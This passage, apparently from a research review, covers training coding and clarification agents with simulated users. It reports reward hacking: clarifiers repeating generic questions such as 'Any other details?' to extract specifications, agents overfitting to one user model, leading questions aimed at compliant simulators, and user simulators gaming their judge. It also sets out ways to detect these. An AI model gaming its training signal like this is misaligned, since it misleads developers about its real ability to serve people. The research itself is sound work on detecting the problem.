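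Suppose an agent tries eight questions about "remove duplicate records". Seven are specific and earn an information-gain reward of 0.32 each. The eighth is "Any other details?", which earns 0.93 because the simulated user recites the specification (both numbers come from the invented example in the section on CLARITI). In group-relative training, the generic question gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each specific question about −0.38. This single attempt makes the generic question more likely and the seven specific questions less likely. Because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, a generic question that earned only 0.33 would get the same advantage. Once the agent asks the generic question in all eight attempts, the group contains no specific question to compare it with, and training cannot bring the specific questions back.

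### A customer who always has one more detail

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* gives the clearest report of this, from its customer-service experiments. In preliminary runs, the researchers trained their clarifier with the benchmark's standard simulated user, which is instructed to reveal information gradually and talk naturally. This user responded to questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The reward rises as the goal becomes easier to predict, so the clarifier soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly. It earned high rewards in training, but the researchers say that it failed in more complex cases that required precise details and that its conversations fell into unnatural loops.

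The instruction to reveal information gradually is sensible, since people rarely state everything at once. But it means the simulated user starts with undisclosed details, and a cooperative model will reveal another each time the agent prompts it.

For the main training runs, the researchers wrote a strict simulator that answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the agent to be more specific. If the agent copies the placeholder text from a template instead of writing a question, the simulator replies, "Who are you talking to?" This rule suggests that the agent sometimes did so.

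The researchers report the exploit but give no success rate, reward curve or count of generic questions for a clarifier trained with the standard user, so their results don't show how much the strict user helped. They also tested with the standard user, which would still reward a generic question. The exploit relied on repetition, so it is somewhat reassuring that the trained clarifier asked only 1.3 questions per task.

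### A more predictable user

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested simulator exploitation in a controlled experiment. Their agents use tools to change database records rather than write software. For example, an agent might book a business trip within company rules. The reward depends on how closely the database matches the correct result, so, as with hidden tests, satisfying the simulated user can't raise the reward unless the work is right.

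Zeng and colleagues trained the same 32B Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The two runs differed only in the user's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0.1 the user gives nearly the same reply whenever it gets the same message, and at 1.0 its replies vary much more. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the user.

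| | Trained with the user at 0.1 | Trained with the user at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user | Stable | Stable |
| Test with GPT-4.1 as the user | Retail score peaked around steps 600–700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually higher |

Zeng and colleagues plot the fall in the agent's score with GPT-4.1 but don't state its size. The higher training reward at 0.1 isn't evidence of exploitation in itself, because a consistent user is easier to work with. The fall is better evidence, because if the agent had become less capable in general, its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 should have dropped as well.

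The experiment doesn't identify what the agent learned. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it may have found phrases that draw extra hints. It may also have grown used to DeepSeek's phrasing and misunderstood GPT-4.1, which would be ordinary overfitting. A strict simulator might prevent the extra hints but wouldn't help with the misunderstandings.

The result also bears on the paper's headline figure, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user during both training and that test, whereas GPT-4.1 simulated the user for many of the models in the comparison. Training at a temperature of 1.0 should have limited the problem, but a score with GPT-4.1 as the user would be more convincing.

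### Users who approve wrong work

Language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which is known as sycophancy. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users that accept wrong answers or give away the right ones too early. The simulated user's instructions may contribute to this. Wang, Yuan and colleagues tell theirs that someone with little knowledge of the subject might not notice incorrect statements. This is true of people, but an agent can exploit it.

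In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, to edit documents and to help with mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B played the user during training. In one version it was given written instructions, and in another it was first trained to imitate the user's side of example conversations. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in the tests. The editing score is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the final document matches a target text.

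| Agent | Editing score | Tokens generated in editing | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% |
| Trained on fixed conversations | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% |
| Trained live, user with instructions only | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% |
| Trained live, user trained on examples | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% |

The editing agent scored lower after live training with the first user than with no training. The drop, averaged over three runs, is much larger than the variation between runs. But the same kind of user helped in mathematics, so a flawed simulated user doesn't always ruin the training.

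These results don't show which flaw caused the damage. The editing reward came from comparing the final document with the target, so the user's approval couldn't raise it directly. But the simulated user had access to the target, and an agent that learned to get the user to reveal parts of it would do well in training and badly with a user who revealed less. An easily satisfied user might also have ended conversations before the agent could correct its mistakes.

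Hidden tests protect a coding agent's reward from the simulated user's mistaken approval, because a broken function still fails the tests even if the user calls it perfect. But if the reward includes the user's satisfaction or a judge's impression of the conversation, the agent can increase its reward by explaining bad code confidently.

### Accuracy that disappears during training

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an agent's results with a simulated user can differ from its results with real ones. For a policy $\pi$ and a conversation of $H$ turns,

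$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward for one turn, and $\delta_i$ the average difference between the two users' reply probabilities at turn $i$. It ranges from 0, if they reply identically, to 2, if they never give the same reply. Early differences get more weight because they affect every later turn.

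With ten turns and a $\delta_i$ of 0.02 at each, the limit is $1.1\,R_{\max}$, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. But this formula allows for a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, as with hidden tests, the weights $(H-i)$ drop out and the limit is $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$, or $0.2\,R_{\max}$ in this example. Wang and colleagues' own experiments also give a reward only at the end.

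The bound holds for one fixed policy, and $\delta_i$ depends on the messages that policy produces. Suppose real and simulated users answer specific questions identically but never give the same reply to "Any other details?" An untrained agent that asks this in 1% of its turns has a $\delta_i$ of 0.02. If it learns to ask this in every turn, $\delta_i$ rises to 2, although the simulated user hasn't changed. A simulated user can therefore pass a careful comparison with people before training but be a poor substitute for them by the end of it.

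### Leading questions about code

None of these experiments trained an agent to write code. The best evidence on coding is that PPP's agent kept its learned behavior with four simulated users other than the one it trained with. This is fairly reassuring, but all five were language models and could share a weakness that people don't have.

One likely exploit is asking leading questions, such as "I'll keep the newest record, is that right?" A compliant simulated user might say yes whatever the specification requires. If the reward depends only on passing tests, a false yes doesn't help the agent, and training should discourage relying on it. A reward for easy questions or an interactive style could still encourage the agent to ask leading questions.

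A simulated user that checks every assumption can cause trouble even when the reward is based on tests. Suppose the function should keep either the newest record or the oldest, with equal probability, and the agent always proposes the newest. The simulated user corrects a wrong proposal 90% of the time, but a busy person who skims the message does so only 30% of the time. Both give the right answer to an open question, "Which record should I keep?", 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

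| The agent's question | Ends up with the right rule, simulated user | Ends up with the right rule, busy person |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll keep the newest, is that right?" | 95% | 65% |
| "Which record should I keep?" | 90% | 90% |

Training would favor the leading question, even though it works much worse with a busy person. The agent could go further and list ten guesses in one message for the simulated user to mark right or wrong. A language model that has the specification will check all ten, while a person might reply "looks good" after reading the first three.

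### Telling exploitation from skill

Testing the agent with a different simulated user is the most direct way to detect exploitation, provided that the tests are repeated throughout training. In the LOGIGEN experiment, a single test with GPT-4.1 at step 600 would not have revealed a problem. The new user also has to behave differently from the original. Two cooperative models may both answer "Any other details?" with the next requirement, so replacing one with the other wouldn't expose an agent that relies on this, but replacing a cooperative user with a strict one would.

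An easier test is to raise the temperature of the simulated user from training. If the trained agent's success rate falls much further than an untrained agent's, the trained agent was probably relying on particular replies. The comparison is needed because a more random user also makes more mistakes, which can lower any agent's success rate. The test can miss an agent that exploits a strong habit of the user. For example, a user that nearly always reveals the next detail may still do so at a higher temperature, but in more varied words.

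Another approach is to check whether the agent can predict how the simulator will respond. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to write profitable plans under simulated regulations, with a second model as the simulator that scored them. They wanted to know whether the plans exploited gaps in the regulations or the simulator's own preferences. They showed the policy model 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, with one plan that had earned points and one that hadn't, and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time across both orders. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it mostly preferred whichever plan it saw first.

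Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the plans weren't merely exploiting the simulator's preferences. The evidence is weak because reinforcement learning can make a phrase more likely without enabling the model to predict that the phrase will work. Good predictions would also be hard to interpret, since a model might simply recognize a good plan. A test of a coding agent should therefore use pairs of questions that developers consider equally useful. If the agent could reliably predict which question would get the fuller reply, it would have learned something about the simulated user that is unrelated to the question's quality.

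Reading the questions also helps, because a clarifier that keeps asking for additional information is easy to spot. Developers can track the share of questions that would fit any task unchanged. They also need to check the simulated user's replies. Liu and colleagues had people review how their simulator interpreted 64 plans from early, middle and late in training, and the reviewers accepted its interpretation in 89.8% of 128 judgments. Developers could review a simulated user in a similar way by looking at questions from each stage and saying whether they would have replied as it did.

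### What the remedies leave open

A strict prompt can block an exploit that the designers know about, but it may not block exploits they haven't anticipated. For example, an agent could learn to ask every time, "What are the rules for matching, ordering, missing values and errors?" This question sounds specific, but it would suit almost any task that involves a list of records.

Strict simulated users also discourage some reasonable questions. Before deleting records, a careful engineer might ask their owner, "Is there anything unusual about these records?" and learn that some married couples share an email address, which the engineer would never have thought to ask about. A strict simulator may well answer "No, that's all", which is false if the specification contains further requirements. Replying "Could you be more specific?" withholds the same information without misleading the agent.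 But the agent still learns that open questions are useless, which is correct only if the people it will work for rarely answer them.

Varying the simulated user means the agent earns less reward by exploiting any single habit. Zeng and colleagues varied only the temperature, and they propose using several models, a range of personalities and users who interrupt. In group-relative training, every attempt at a task should face the same kind of user. Otherwise, an attempt can score highest in its group because its user was generous, and the algorithm will reinforce whatever the agent said to that user. Variety doesn't remove habits that all the users share, and similar training in being helpful can give most language models the same habits.

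Training the simulated user to resemble people addresses the cause more directly, and it gave the best results in Wang and colleagues' experiments. However, Qwen3-235B, rather than a person, played the user in all the example conversations (16,028 about editing and 1,860 about mathematics) and again in the tests. The training simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, although Wang and colleagues call the tests independent of it. The improvement is good evidence that it helps to train with a user like the one in the test, but the experiments don't show whether the same method would prepare an agent for people.

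Real conversations would be better examples, but they would go out of date as the agent changes. Wang and colleagues' examples came from conversations with the untrained agent, and the simulated user stayed fixed while the agent changed. Such examples contain few of the strange questions that an agent might discover later, so the simulated user has little to imitate when it receives them. Developers could retrain the simulated user on new conversations between people and each version of the agent, but this would require some of the human work that simulated users are supposed to save.

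## Evidence from real users and from other simulators

An agent that has learned to ask good questions should still ask them when someone other than its training simulator answers. The cheapest way to test this is to have a different language model play the user. Tests with people cost more, and few of them involve code.

### Five simulated users from one company

Sun and colleagues trained PPP's agent with GPT-5-Nano as the user. They then had four other models play the user while the agent looked for the functions that needed editing.

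| Simulated user | Task score (F1) | Preference score | Effort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.06 | 83.25 | 89.45 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.66 | 83.73 | 85.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.65 | 95.88 | 86.90 |
| GPT-5-Nano (used in training) | 56.26 | 89.26 | 75.55 |
| GPT-4o | 54.66 | 92.12 | 74.85 |

With the new users, the task score stayed between 54.66 and 58.06, so the agent can't have relied much on phrases that work only on GPT-5-Nano. The other two scores are harder to interpret because the simulated user rates the effort of its own answers and judges some of the preferences, so changing the user also changes the judge. The questions may have been easier for GPT-5 to answer, or GPT-5 may just rate more leniently.

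This is weak evidence about real users. All five models come from OpenAI and may be cooperative in similar ways, which swapping one for another wouldn't reveal. The published comparison also doesn't report results for the untrained agent with the four new simulated users, so it doesn't show how much of the 18-point gain from training remains with them.

Sun and colleagues also tested eight user preferences kept out of training, and the agent improved on all of them as training went on. Without the preference reward, its score for writing questions in JSON fell from about 1.00 to 0.30. But these preferences mostly concern form, such as asking in exactly three sentences, and a real developer is more likely to be tired or mistaken than to set such rules.

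The simulated user in *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that knows the full text of a bug report but not the solution, the tests or the comments on the report. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard agent solved an average of 32.9% across four models. An agent that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had designed to resolve ambiguity by asking questions averaged 44.1% and did better with every model. Getting an agent to ask thus helps even when the simulated user doesn't come from OpenAI and hasn't seen a list of the files to change. But these agents followed instructions and had no special training, so the result doesn't show whether trained habits carry over to other simulated users.

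### Ten people who had seen the tests

Mu and colleagues recruited ten people to answer ClarifyGPT's questions. Five were graduate students, two were senior researchers and three were industry developers, and all had at least three years of Python experience. ClarifyGPT asked an average of 2.85 questions about each of the 140 MBPP-sanitized problems it classified as ambiguous. Three people answered the questions for each problem, and Mu and colleagues averaged the results.

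| Source of the answers | GPT-4's pass rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 70.96% | 303 |
| Simulated user | 78.69% | 336 |
| Ten people | 80.80% | 345 |

(The last column is calculated from the percentages.) The gain was slightly smaller with the simulated user than with people, so the simulation slightly underestimated the benefit of human answers. The paper's summary column can give the opposite impression because it lists an average of 70.50 for people, over two sets of tests, and 75.75 for the simulated user, over four. On the same two sets, the simulated user's average is 68.58.

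But unlike ordinary users, the participants didn't want the programs for themselves. They worked out what each program should do from its tests, after practicing on questionnaires with suitable answers filled in. They had no reason to change their minds, and the questionnaires didn't interrupt their work. ClarifyGPT also involves no training, so its model had learned no habits from the simulated user that could carry over to people.

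### 201 people writing documents

Wu and colleagues tested a trained model with people, but none of the tasks involved coding. They hired 201 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of three assistants, without being told which: Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. The participants first answered a few questions about their topic, so they began with a rough idea and no finished text to reveal. In this respect they were more like real users than Mu and colleagues' participants.

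CollabLLM did best. Of its users, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for plain Llama, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. They also finished 10.4% faster than users of plain Llama and 15.6% faster than users of Llama prompted to ask questions. One user of the prompted version complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Asking questions can therefore save people time, but simply prompting a model to ask them may slow people down.

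The groups were small. The percentages fit 58 people using CollabLLM and 61 using plain Llama, of whom 33 and 24 gave a "very good" rating. This difference could be chance, though the difference in engagement is more convincing. The headline 17.6% increase in satisfaction matches the gap of 17.6 percentage points between the two "very good" shares.

The study also provides little evidence about users' patience, because participants had to complete at least eight turns and were paid $10 per conversation, which gave them a reason to continue even if they found the questions tiresome. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given, and its reward barely discourages such repeated questions. The result also may not generalize, since Suh, Raj and colleagues found that gains from training with a similar simulated user didn't carry over to people.

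### How often deployed agents ask

King and Flanigan cite *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time. The sessions come from developers who use Entire, a tool that records conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. The developers choose to turn on recording and publish the recorded sessions with their projects.

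The figures that King and Flanigan quote presumably come from the first release, in April 2026. By September the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, with over 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 projects. The newer figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are:

| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Claude Code asks for clarification | 3.0–3.2% |
| The user interrupts it | 3.5–5.2% |
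| The user pushes back after it finishes | About 46% |

The ranges cover sessions in which the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the code. Users pushed back about 15 times as often as Claude Code asked a question. The apparent rise in asking since April may not be a trend, because the number of projects more than tripled over the same period.

The 3% may be too low. Baumann and colleagues illustrate these stops with Claude Code's tool for asking the user questions. If they count only uses of that tool, they miss questions at the end of an ordinary message. They note that their figure is much lower than the one McCain and colleagues at Anthropic report. The pushback figure depends on labels from a language model. Baumann and colleagues checked these labels against human experts but advise readers not to take them at face value.

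The 46% counts all pushback, including corrections, rejections and reports that the code doesn't work, so it also doesn't measure how often the agent should have asked. In one of the paper's examples, a user points out a data field that the agent overlooked but could have found by itself. In another, the agent claims to have fixed a feature that is still broken. But if a question could have prevented one pushback in ten, asking would have been useful in about 4.6% of turns, which is more often than Claude Code asks now.

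The data can't show whether asking a question would have worked, because nobody knows how the same session would have gone if the agent had asked one. The developers are also early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

### Users without a complete specification

In the training setups, the simulated user knows from the start what the finished code should do. Real users differ from it in ways that affect what an agent should learn.

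Real users may not know what they want. Baumann and colleagues describe one type of user, the "vague requester", who gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. If the agent asks which of two duplicate records to keep, this user might reply, "Whichever you think is best." The user would accept either record, even though a hidden test would accept only one. The agent could have made a sensible choice without asking and told the user what it chose.

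Some users change their minds. One in the recordings first wanted to hide a command and later decided to remove it. Baumann and colleagues classify 4.6% of sessions as mind-changing when the agent writes nearly all the code, and 8.0% otherwise. A fixed specification leaves out these changes, so an agent trained on one has no incentive to check whether an earlier answer still holds.

The most common type is the "expert nitpicker", whose goal stays the same but who keeps correcting details. This user resembles the holder of a hidden specification, but reveals the details on seeing something wrong. Plans also seem to draw out details. Presenting a finished plan accounts for only 0.1% of Claude Code's tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Showing a plan may be a good way to learn what a user wants, but a setup that rewards only explicit questions wouldn't teach a model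 to do this.

People also give wrong answers. Baumann and colleagues label what users want and how they push back, but not whether their answers are correct, so the recordings give no error rate to build into a simulated user.

Finally, people lose patience. As an invented example, suppose that an agent succeeds 40% of the time without asking and 80% with one answer, and that a user who gives up gets nothing. The first question is worth asking if the chance that it drives the user away is below 50%. If a second answer would raise the success rate only to 85%, asking for it is a mistake even at a 6% chance of losing the user. An agent can't learn this difference from a simulated user who always replies.

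*SWE-chat* can't supply the real probabilities, because a session may never enter the data if the developer abandons all of the agent's work. The average recorded session scores 73.2 out of 100 for success, but Baumann and colleagues estimate that the true average would be 58.6 if abandoned failures missing from the data made up 20% of all sessions.

### Simulated users built from recordings

Recorded sessions can make simulated users more realistic. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns these sessions into repeatable coding tasks in which a simulated user pursues the original person's goals and steps in only under conditions taken from the recording. The benchmark grades the final code separately from the simulated user's behavior, including how much of the original intent the simulated user conveyed. This is useful because an agent shouldn't be penalized for missing a requirement that the simulated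 user left out.

*SWE-WhatIf* uses 89 sessions, 24 from a newer release of *SWE-chat* and the rest from *SWE-Together*. For the 24, its researchers kept only sessions with at least three user messages. This filter gives the simulated user more to imitate, but it excludes anyone who gave up after the first reply. All but seven of the 89 sessions are in English.

*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) starts from existing benchmarks rather than recordings of real users. It gives 75 tasks with complete instructions to a simulated user with a persona, who introduces the work over several turns. According to Baumann and colleagues, it also bases the simulated user on interactions in *SWE-chat*. The benchmark tasks come with tests, but they don't come from real users who wanted the code. Recordings show what real users wanted, though only what came up while they worked with one particular agent.

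King and Flanigan's simulated user checks each reply before sending it and rewrites any in which it claims to have run the code. This suits their setup, where the user has no access to the code. But developers in *SWE-chat* try out the agent's work and report what is broken. An agent trained with a user who can't test its work would have more reason to ask questions in advance than it would with a real developer.

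### Can people tell the difference?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulated user to write replies that pass for a real person's. Their data come from conversations with chatbots and discussions on Reddit, not from coding. They start with Qwen3-8B, have it imitate real replies, and then train it with GRPO. A larger model sees a real reply and a generated one and gives a score $s$ from 1, if it thinks the person wrote the real one, to 7, if it thinks the person wrote the generated one. The reward is

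$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The limit of 5 exists because, in early runs, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. Simulated users can exploit their judge during training, much as agents can exploit a simulated user.

Capable models did not necessarily simulate users convincingly. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated GPT-5's replies as barely more human than those of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, and many were long and cautious, like an assistant's. So replacing GPT-5-Nano with GPT-5 in PPP's swap test may not have given the agent a more realistic user.

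Wang, Zhang and colleagues also asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. The table gives the share of judgments in which they chose the generated reply.

| Training of the simulated user | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the real user | 57% | 50% |

At 50%, people can't tell the generated reply from the real one. At 57%, they chose the generated reply more often, so that score isn't strictly closer to human behavior than 50%. On chat, imitation alone was enough to fool people.

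A simulated user could pass this test and still be unsafe for training a coding agent, because a reply such as "No, that's all" can sound human and be false. The test also uses replies to ordinary messages, whereas the bound derived by Wang, Yuan and colleagues depends on replies to the trained agent's messages.

A randomized trial with developers would measure the effect directly. They would bring their own unfinished tasks and work with either the trained agent or the same model before training. The trial would need about 1,600 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55%. It would be far larger than Wu and colleagues' study but would need fewer sessions in total than *SWE-chat* collected in its first eight months. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PPP lacks a study with people.
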